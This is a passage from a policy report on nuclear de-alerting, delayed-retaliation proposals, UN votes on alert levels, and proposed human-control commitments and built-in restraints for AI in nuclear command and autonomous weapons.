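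After two days, A has 200 missiles ready and B has 100. If A fires two warheads at each of B's ready missiles, it can expect to destroy 96 of them. B would have about four ready missiles left, and A would still be readying twice as many missiles a day as B. B's leaders can foresee this, so they have a reason to fire their 100 missiles first or to launch them at the first sign of an attack.

If both countries had kept all their missiles on alert, A would have had to fire all 400 to destroy 320, leaving B with 80. If both had left every missile off alert, neither could have attacked. The danger is greatest when each side has only some of its missiles ready. Leaders who understood this might put off re-alerting for fear of provoking an attack, and wait too long.

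Keeping submarines at sea is the best answer to this objection. Suppose A and B each also have four hidden submarines with 80 warheads apiece. After A's attack on the second day, B would still have 320 warheads that A could not find. A would gain very little by winning the race, and B might decide that it didn't need to restore its silo missiles.

The review's argument is therefore much stronger against keeping fewer submarines at sea than against lowering the readiness of silo missiles. The argument is also more persuasive for a country that doubts its submarines can stay hidden. Russia relies more on land-based missiles than the United States does, so its leaders may have more to fear from a race to put forces back on alert.

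Keeping today's alert levels would not prevent every race to raise readiness in a crisis, because either country can still load its bombers and send more submarines to sea, and the other may respond. De-alerting would add hundreds of missiles to those preparations. Brown and Lewis think the risk would be greatest if each government felt it had to return its missiles to alert on a rigid schedule. They also warn that slowing some weapons without changing strategy could put a president under more pressure.

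### Exposed warheads, hidden switches and deterrence

Storing warheads could also make them easier to destroy. The 400 American silo missiles are spread over a vast area, and an attacker would need at least one warhead for each. If crews moved the missiles' warheads into storage at the three bases that run them, an attacker might need only a handful of warheads. Even conventional weapons could do serious damage.

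Opening a switch to block launch leaves each warhead in its silo, which is as hard to destroy as before, but a rival cannot see the switch from outside. Piling soil on the silo lids may be the best compromise, since satellites could see it and the warheads would remain spread out. However, a determined government might clear the soil within hours.

Inspections could help verify measures that satellites cannot detect. If a new treaty let inspectors visit 18 randomly chosen silos each year out of a country's 400, and the country had secretly closed the switches in 40, the inspectors would have about an 86 percent chance of finding at least one violation. With only four closed switches, the chance would fall to 17 percent, but four missiles could not destroy hundreds of silos.

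Inspections are therefore reasonably good at exposing large-scale cheating that lasts for a year, but they cannot prevent crews from closing every switch the day after the inspectors leave. A treaty would need a way to detect this quickly, such as seals that send a signal when someone breaks them. Each government would also have to trust that the signals did not help its rival aim at the silos. With New START gone, no treaty inspections remain to build on.

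Supporters of high readiness also fear that de-alerting would weaken deterrence. An enemy that knew the silo missiles could not be launched in time might be more willing to attack them, and allies that rely on American protection might lose confidence in it. Submarines could still retaliate, which resolves much of this objection, but not for someone who expects better sensors to make them easier to find.

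China's experience offers evidence both for and against lowering alert levels. It kept nearly all its warheads in storage for decades, and nobody attacked them, even though it had far fewer weapons than the United States or Russia. If the Pentagon is right that China now wants to be able to launch on warning, its leaders may have concluded that a stored force would not survive a modern attack.

In 1998 a Defense Science Board task force called it "unwise in the extreme" to disturb the stability of American forces over a danger that de-alerting them would not address. Much of the concern at the time was about Russia's forces and its weakened warning system. The task force was right that de-alerting American missiles would not repair Russia's warning satellites, but it might help Russian officers recognise a false warning. If they knew that American silo missiles needed a day to launch, they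 would have a strong reason to doubt a report that hundreds were already in the air.

### A hundred simulated wars

The most direct attempt to test these objections is *One Hundred Nuclear Wars* (2011), by Bruce Blair, Matthew McKinzie and three retired Russian officers, Victor Esin, Valery Yarynich and Pavel Zolotarev. The paper examines whether the United States and Russia could deter each other with smaller forces that were off alert, even if both had limited missile defences.

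Blair and his colleagues used a Monte Carlo force-exchange model, which simulates the same attack many times. In each run, the computer decides at random whether each warhead works and destroys its target, using probabilities the modellers chose. It then counts the weapons left for retaliation and calculates how many would get past the defences. The results show how often an attacker would escape serious retaliation. Blair and his colleagues divided the forces into a group that could return to alert fairly quickly and another that would take much longer.

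They concluded that both countries could make deep cuts and take their weapons off alert without giving either a good reason to strike first, as long as missile defences stayed limited. Their result is a direct answer to the 2010 review, because it suggests that governments can design an off-alert force in which re-alerting first would bring no worthwhile advantage.

The condition about missile defences matters. Suppose an attack leaves a country with 80 usable single-warhead missiles, and each of the attacker's interceptors has a 50 percent chance of stopping a warhead.

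| Attacker's interceptors | Interceptors fired at each warhead | Warheads expected to get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 80 | 1 | 40 |
| 240 | 3 | 10 |
| 400 | 5 | 2 or 3 |

*Arithmetic with invented numbers.*

A defence that could do little against a full attack by hundreds of missiles might stop the few that survived a first strike. A large American shield such as Golden Dome would therefore make it harder to persuade Russia or China to take weapons off alert, even if the shield worked less well than promised.

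The model also leaves out much of what makes a crisis dangerous. It counts surviving warheads but does not account for how frightened leaders would be, whether they would believe the calculation, or whether their orders would still reach the missiles. Even if a model showed that neither side could gain from an attack, a government might start re-alerting because it feared what its rival believed.

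### Changing the decision instead

A U.S. president could drop launch on warning from the war plans without changing any missiles. The United States would then plan to ride out an attack before retaliating. This would cost almost nothing and, most importantly, could not start a race to re-alert, because the missiles would still be on alert. But the change would be impossible to verify and easy to reverse, so it would reassure a rival less than hardware changes would.

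American policy has already moved partly in this direction. In 2013 President Obama directed the Pentagon to look for further ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in its planning, while keeping the ability to do it. But Butler and Blair had both complained that such policies did not change the military's plans and exercises.

Brown and Lewis propose changing the instructions for military planners. The instructions would no longer require a prompt response, but would require several options that assume the president will withhold the weapons for days or longer. The armed forces would have to deploy and train on that assumption and be able to draw up new options once the president knew what had happened. Brown and Lewis describe this as "putting time on the clock" rather than "lengthening the fuse".

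Some forces would remain on alert under the plan. A submarine would stay ready so that the president could wait until officers had confirmed that an attack was real and determined how large it was and who had launched it.

The 2010 review had also promised to give presidents as much time as possible, but it proposed smaller steps: better command systems and a study of new ways to base ICBMs. Brown and Lewis expected these to make only a small difference. Mobile missiles would be harder to destroy than missiles in silos, but they doubted that the Air Force could afford them, given its experience with two such projects in the 1980s.

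If the attack is real, a president who waits would probably lose most of the 400 silo missiles, which carry about 23 percent of deployed US warheads. The United States might also lose bombers on the ground and submarines in port. The president, or a successor, would need communications that still worked after nuclear explosions. A plan to wait for days therefore depends on the kind of well-protected command system that critics of an American dead hand recommend.

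### Winnefeld's "decide under attack"

Admiral James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, has proposed a way for presidents to order retaliation without making it final. Based on the many exercises he has watched, he thinks it highly likely that a president would be uncertain in the minutes available. Winnefeld (2019) warns in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* that the president would see only two choices, to launch immediately or do nothing.

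Under his "decide under attack" option, the president would order retaliation while the incoming missiles were still in flight, but set it to begin a few hours later. Submarine missiles, bombers that had already taken off and any surviving ICBMs would carry it out. If no warheads arrived, the president would cancel the order before anything was fired. If the attack was real and killed the president, the retaliation would still go ahead.

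| Situation | Choice between launching now and doing nothing | With a delayed order |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack, president is convinced | Immediate retaliation | The president can still launch immediately |
| Real attack, president is unsure | The president may fail to respond | Retaliation follows within hours |
| False warning, president holds fire | A close call | A close call |
| False warning, president orders retaliation | Nuclear war by mistake | The president cancels the order |

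*Adapted from Winnefeld.*

If the president survived a real attack, he or she could also change the response during the delay as more information came in. Bombers already offer some of this flexibility because their crews can turn back. Winnefeld replies that bombers make up only a small part of the force, are rarely on alert and might not survive or stay in contact.

A delayed order to retaliate might be impossible to cancel if the warning was false but the president then died or lost contact with the forces. Winnefeld considers this risk tiny because it would require a false warning, an order to retaliate and the loss of the president or the command system, all within a few hours. That is true if the failures are unrelated, but he also mentions that a cyber attack could cause a false warning, and the same attack might damage the communications needed to cancel the order.

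The proposal would also do little to restrain a president who was completely convinced by a false warning. That president could still start a war, because the proposal keeps the option of an immediate launch and the ICBMs that make it possible. Winnefeld wants to keep this option because he thinks the speed of ICBMs is useful and the different nuclear forces protect against faults in one another. His proposal is therefore easier to combine with existing policy than a ban on launch on warning, but it removes less of the risk.

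Winnefeld wants adversaries to know about the option, so that they cannot hope to escape retaliation by confusing or killing the president. He says it differs from Russia's Dead Hand because a person would still make the decision. Dumbacher thinks the armed forces are unlikely to adopt the option because of problems with deterrence and with reassuring allies. An enemy might, for example, hope to use the extra hours to destroy more of the bombers or communications. But the enemy could not count on finding the submarines, so the delay would be a poor reason to attack.

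### A plan in phases

Changes to plans and hardware can also work together. In 2015 a commission led by General James Cartwright, a former head of Strategic Command, published *De-Alerting and Stabilizing the World's Nuclear Force Postures* for Global Zero, a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons. The commission's members were retired officers, officials and experts.

The commission wanted the United States and Russia to begin by removing launch on warning from their plans and exercises. They would then take their weapons off high alert in stages over about ten years, until launching them required 24 to 72 hours of preparation. Other nuclear-armed states would eventually accept similar limits.

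This order has practical advantages. A change of plans needs no inspectors, so the two governments could make it quickly. Standing down forces gradually would let each side check the other's progress and stop if it found cheating. But every stage would need a level of cooperation that the two countries no longer have. Blair co-founded Global Zero, so the commission's proposals do not independently confirm the 2011 model.

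### The votes at the United Nations

Most governments have supported lower alert levels for years. In 2007 Chile, New Zealand, Nigeria, Sweden and Switzerland proposed a UN General Assembly resolution that called for taking all nuclear weapons off high alert. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 124 votes to 3, with 34 abstentions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN c'tee*. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, China abstained and Russia did not vote.

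John Duncan, the British disarmament ambassador, said his country had already "done a lot of de-alerting". He thought governments should concentrate on the number of weapons and on stopping their spread. An American spokesman said the United States had to manage its forces to protect its own security and meet its commitments to allies.

The full Assembly adopted the resolution that December by 139 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions. By 2014 support had grown to 166 votes, with 4 against and 11 abstentions, but Russia had joined the opponents. Assembly resolutions are not legally binding, and this one did not change the position of the countries with the most weapons on alert.

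The United Nations reported that the committee approved the resolution again in November 2020. The resolution does not appear in the United Nations' *List of draft proposals at the 77th session* (2022) or in the list in Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024).

India's resolution "Reducing nuclear danger" has kept de-alerting on the agenda. It asks for a review of nuclear doctrines and for steps that include de-alerting. The Assembly adopted it by 124 votes to 50 in 2024. The vote in 2025 was 117 to 50, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The resolution covers more than alert levels, so its larger opposition does not show that support for lowering them has collapsed.

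Proponents have also sought commitments through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. At its 2000 review conference, members agreed on the need for measures to reduce the operational status of nuclear weapons. The 2026 conference ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, 2026). In October, a broader disarmament resolution led by Japan won 150 votes in the UN committee, but China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained.

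### The politics in the United States

American presidents have found it hard to keep campaign promises to lower alert levels. In 2000 George W. Bush said the country should remove as many weapons as possible from "hair-trigger status". Two years later, his administration's nuclear review concluded that American weapons were not on hair-trigger alert. Barack Obama promised in 2007 to work with Russia to take both countries' missiles off hair-trigger alert, but his administration's 2010 review kept the existing posture.

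More recently, there has been pressure to raise alert levels. In 2023 a bipartisan commission set up by Congress to study US strategic posture recommended preparing to put part of the future bomber fleet on continuous alert, given the prospect of facing two major nuclear rivals, Russia and China. This would protect some bombers from a surprise attack. If the bombers stayed on the ground while on alert, it would also avoid the armed flights that led to the crashes at Palomares and Thule. But crews would again keep nuclear weapons loaded on aircraft, and a rival might see the change as preparation for war.

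Dumbacher wrote in late 2025 that the Trump administration could either restate the 2022 policy on launch under attack or change it in its own defence strategy. She thought major reforms to how the United States would retaliate were unlikely.

Congress has also limited what a president can do. Beginning with the defense act for 2017, it has repeatedly barred the Pentagon from spending money to reduce the responsiveness or alert level of ICBMs, or to deploy fewer than 400 of them. The ban exempts work such as maintenance and safety. It covers only one year's funding at a time, so Congress has to keep renewing it.

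Such a ban would stop a president from ordering crews to pin open the safety switches across the missile force, even as part of a deal with Russia, unless Congress agreed. It would probably not stop a president from changing the war plans. A president could tell the armed forces to prepare for delayed retaliation, or adopt Winnefeld's option, while every missile stayed as ready as it is now.

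## Limits proposed for automated and autonomous responses

Some proposals would lower alert levels to give people more time before a nuclear launch. Others would limit what machines may do, by requiring human control of nuclear weapons or building restraints into autonomous weapons. For nuclear weapons, governments have mostly relied on promises whose terms are hard to define.

### Promises about nuclear launch

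The United States, Britain, France and China have each said that people will control the use of nuclear weapons, but only in political statements that a later government could drop. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Britain and France have a broader policy, which they set out with the United States in a paper for the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promise human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision, which covers assessing a warning and sending an order as well as the leader's choice.

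The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) quotes both promises but none by Russia. Russian doctrine leaves nuclear decisions to the president, but that is not a promise about automation. If Viktor Khalin is right that Perimeter has an automatic mode, Russia could make such a promise only by giving up that mode or defining human control loosely enough to allow it.

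### Resolution 80/23

Mexico proposed the resolution, and the Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demands "human control and oversight" of the systems that command nuclear weapons, whether or not they include AI, until governments have eliminated the weapons. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to report voluntarily on how they carry out those policies.

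Six of the nine votes against the resolution came from nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). Three of the six had already promised something close to the resolution's terms, so they probably did not object to human control itself.

Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links the American vote on the nuclear resolution to the Trump administration's hostility to international control of AI. American diplomats gave that reason for opposing a separate resolution on military AI, which they said could lead to "a global governance regime". This hostility could plausibly explain the American vote on the nuclear resolution, but not the British and French votes, since neither country opposed the separate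 resolution. Britain and France may have disliked the scope of the nuclear resolution, which covers whole command systems and not only critical actions.

The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records more detailed explanations of other governments' votes. India abstained, saying that people would make its nuclear decisions, but that governments did not yet agree on the basic concepts and that AI might improve nuclear command. Japan also abstained and wanted more balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text did not address what human control requires for nuclear weapons specifically. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition without winning over the nuclear-armed states.

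In October 2026, India again told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should decide on nuclear use, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). In November, another committee adopted Russia's resolution on AI, which expressly excludes military uses, according to the Russian news article *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (CNews, 2026).

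The treaty banning nuclear weapons held its first review conference that autumn. Its 75 members warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could increase nuclear risks and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, so the appeal came only from states without nuclear weapons.

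### What a person's approval leaves open

A president who approves a computer's recommendation after two minutes still meets most of these commitments. The table applies each wording to four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Human control of the decision | Human control of all critical actions | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software detects an attack and launches missiles | Violates it | Violates it | Violates it |
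| Leaders switch on an automatic response during a crisis | Arguable | Violates it | Probably violates it |
| Software alone assesses the warning and the president decides | Complies | Probably violates it | Arguable |
| Officers approve the software's assessment without checking it and the president decides | Complies | Complies on paper | Complies on paper |

*Inferences from the wording of each text.*

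The last arrangement is the hardest to rule out, because automation bias could produce it even if nobody planned it. A stricter promise could guarantee officers access to the raw sensor data, a minimum time to examine it, and the right to report no confidence regardless of what the software shows. None of the promises quoted in the resolution includes such conditions.

A precise definition of human control would limit launch on warning as well as AI, so governments that want to keep launch on warning have a reason to avoid one. For example, if officers were entitled to ten minutes to check a warning, the president would have no time to launch the silo missiles before missiles from a nearby submarine arrived.

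### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent examination of whether a country's nuclear systems are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Governments are supposed to repeat it periodically. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for every nuclear-armed state to extend these reviews to AI.

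Isabelle Williams argues that keeping a "human in the loop" is not enough, because AI used for intelligence, targeting or cyber operations can shape what leaders believe before they decide. She adds that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, but she thinks both assumptions may no longer hold.

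William Odom wanted a similar outside inquiry after the false alarms of June 1980. A modern review could feed false data into a warning system during an exercise to see whether officers notice, or look for training data shared by two supposedly independent programs. Reviews would have to keep pace with software updates, because a review every five years would miss most versions of a commercial model that its developer replaces every few months.

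A review's findings would be secret, so a rival could not check them. That matters less than it does for arms control, because a country that fixes a fault in its own warning system makes both sides safer even if the other never learns of it. A government can start a review without waiting for an agreement.

### Restraints inside autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons allow more varied restraints because engineers can build them into the weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that governments limit where, for how long and on what scale such weapons operate.

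Area limits keep opposing drones from patrolling within seconds of each other. If each side's software kept its drones on its own side of a buffer ten kilometres wide, a drone that strayed across would usually be visible for minutes before it reached anything. Time limits end an error even if nobody has noticed it. A drone flying at 30 metres a second with permission to attack for 20 minutes can fly at most 36 kilometres before the permission expires. The military drawback is that an enemy who learns the limits can shelter behind the boundary or wait for the time to run out.

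A weapon can also hold fire by default when it loses contact with its operators. This would stop it from responding to a rival's moves when nobody could correct it. In Perimeter, by contrast, a lost link to the General Staff is one of the conditions that move the system closer to a launch. Holding fire has a serious drawback, because an enemy could disable the weapons by jamming their radios, and jamming is one of the main reasons armed forces want autonomy. A ship's last-resort gun would need an exception, because a threat like the missile that came within about a mile of the *Gravely* leaves no time to restore a link.

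A forced pause before a weapon enters a higher mode would give its crew a chance to notice a mistake. It might have saved the American pilot killed by a Patriot battery on 2 April 2003, if its officers did ready the launchers without realising that the battery was in automatic mode. But a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 18 kilometres during a one-minute pause. Crews expecting an attack would therefore have to choose the higher mode early, and might leave it on longer than necessary.

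Caps on the size of a response limit the damage from an error without making the error less likely. If the 50 patrol drones in the earlier example all mistook a fishing boat for an attacker, a cap of three shots for the whole group would mean the rival faced three shots instead of 50, and the rival might more easily believe they were an accident. However, drones that have lost contact with each other cannot count the group's shots. The commander would have to authorise three of them in advance to fire one shot each, which would leave the other 47 unable to respond to a real attack. For the same reason, a cap makes little sense for defences against incoming missiles.

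Authenticated recall is an order to stop that a weapon obeys only if the order carries the owner's secret code. It can halt an exchange that has already begun, which none of the other restraints is sure to do. The code prevents an enemy from sending the order, but an enemy who stole it could switch off the whole fleet. Jamming could also block the order. Engineers can address this by making permission to fire expire unless the owner renews it every ten minutes, so that a weapon that receives no renewal soon holds fire. This has the same drawback as the hold-fire default.

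### When only one side has a limit

*Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, claims that human oversight on one side may only delay escalation. The earlier example of two defence systems, each set to go one alert level above the other, can test this claim. In this version, a limited system needs a person's approval to go above level 2, and nobody gives it.

| Seconds after the false reading | No limits | Both have the limit | Only A has the limit |
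|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A 2, B 0 | A 2, B 0 | A 2, B 0 |
| 4 | A 2, B 3 | A 2, B 2 | A 2, B 3 |
| 6 | A 4, B 3 | A 2, B 2 | A 2, B 3 |
| 8 | A 4, B 4 | A 2, B 2 | A 2, B 3 |

A's limit works even though B has none, because B's system responds to A's level. When A stops at 2, B stops at 3, and neither reaches the level at which it fires on anything suspicious. The drawback is that A is less ready than B while A's officers work out what has happened.

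The result would be different if A's limit were only a ten-minute pause. Unless someone intervened during the pause, A would go to level 4 when the pause ended, and B would follow. The argument about delay therefore holds for pauses that expire without intervention. It also holds if B's weapons attack regardless of what A does, but then A is facing a real attack, not an escalation that feeds on itself.

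The article proposes a circuit breaker that works on both sides, like the one that stopped trading during the flash crash. Governments would agree on a measure of escalation, which might combine the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons in use. A treaty would require every military AI system to include the breaker. If the measure rose too fast, offensive operations would pause or shrink on all sides, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening.

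An aggressor could try to win by staying just below the level that triggers a pause. The article argues that the measure could cover subtler forms of aggression and allow defenders a proportionate response, and that losing a skirmish is better than a wider war. A government defending its own territory may not accept that loss. The trigger would also be harder to apply than on a financial exchange, where every price is recorded. Two armies would disagree about how many fronts were open, and one might send decoys to trigger a pause just as its rival was gaining ground.

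### Whether a rival could check the settings

A limit on automated responses reassures a rival only if the rival believes the limit is in effect. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast checking AI systems with nuclear inspections, which rely on physical measurements. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz say AI has no equivalent. Researchers are trying to work out how AI systems reach their results, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

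This objection is strongest for rules that depend on judgement, such as recognising a civilian boat. A time limit may take only a few lines of ordinary code, which an inspector could read if the owner agreed to reveal them. Inspectors could also compare digital fingerprints of the installed program and an agreed version, but a match would prove only what was installed on the day of the inspection.

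Some limits also have a physical form or a visible effect, which makes them easier to check.

| Limit | What a rival could check |
|---|---|
| Area and time | Radar can show where the weapons go; inspectors could measure a reduced fuel load |
| Hold fire without contact | Nothing, unless the rival jams the weapons, which would look hostile |
| Pause before a higher mode | Nothing from outside; inspectors could see a physical lock |
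| Cap on response | Inspectors could count the ammunition on board, but not see a cap in software |
| Authenticated recall | A demonstration can prove that recall works, but not that the owner would use it |

*Inferences from how each limit works.*

### The American directive

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the directive aims to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", and it lists software errors, enemy cyber attacks and degraded communications among the causes. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, or else to stop or request operator input. This is a limit of the kind described above, although the commander decides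 how much time and area to allow.

Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision clarified a vague process for reviewing new weapons without imposing major new limits. Officials can waive parts of the process. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days, including the reason for it and how long it should last.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to rewrite the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September, but no new text appears to be public. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the 90-day timetable. Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary what would stop an adversary from manipulating autonomous weapons into hitting friendly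 forces or civilians. That question is worth asking about any limit, because an enemy who knows the rules can try to exploit them.

Other American documents point towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The two statements are compatible if the doctrine describes future weapons and the official was describing current ones.

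Companies can also set limits, but a government may refuse to accept them. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026. Anthropic had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

Other governments can read the directive because it is public, but they cannot see what mode an American weapon is in. The order of June 2026 also shows how quickly a president can reopen the rules.

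### Agreements between governments

On the day it adopted resolution 80/23, the General Assembly also voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to call on members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts especially harmful arms, to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against, and China abstained. The convention works by consensus, so any one of these four states could block a treaty there. A treaty would also face the problem that the same drone could comply with a ban in one operating mode and violate it in another.

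Confidence-building measures reduce risk through openness and cooperation, without agreed cuts or limits on weapons. Fujimoto and Benz think they may suit military AI better than such limits for now. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the one the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. Under the 1972 agreement, warships must avoid collisions and may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships.

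A version for uncrewed vehicles could set minimum distances, ban them from pointing weapons radars at other vessels and require them to signal that nobody is aboard. Cameras and radar can record how a vehicle behaves, so a rival could identify violations without access to its secret software. But repeated violations would be harder to interpret than a captain's recklessness, since they could come from a fault, an order or a software update.

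Incident channels let governments explain what has happened. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a wider dialogue on advanced AI. CNews reports that at the UN Security Council that month, the American representative had rejected global governance of AI, while China's had called for restrictions and close cooperation. The channel fits the American position more easily because it involves only two governments and does not by itself restrict either side's weapons.

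If the channel covers military systems, its value will depend on how soon officials use it and whether the other side believes them. India took two days to admit publicly that it had launched a missile into Pakistan by accident. A clash between drone swarms could be over in minutes, and a government planning an attack might report a malfunction to gain time. An honest explanation would be more convincing if swarms automatically kept logs that nobody could secretly alter, but governments would have to agree beforehand to share them.
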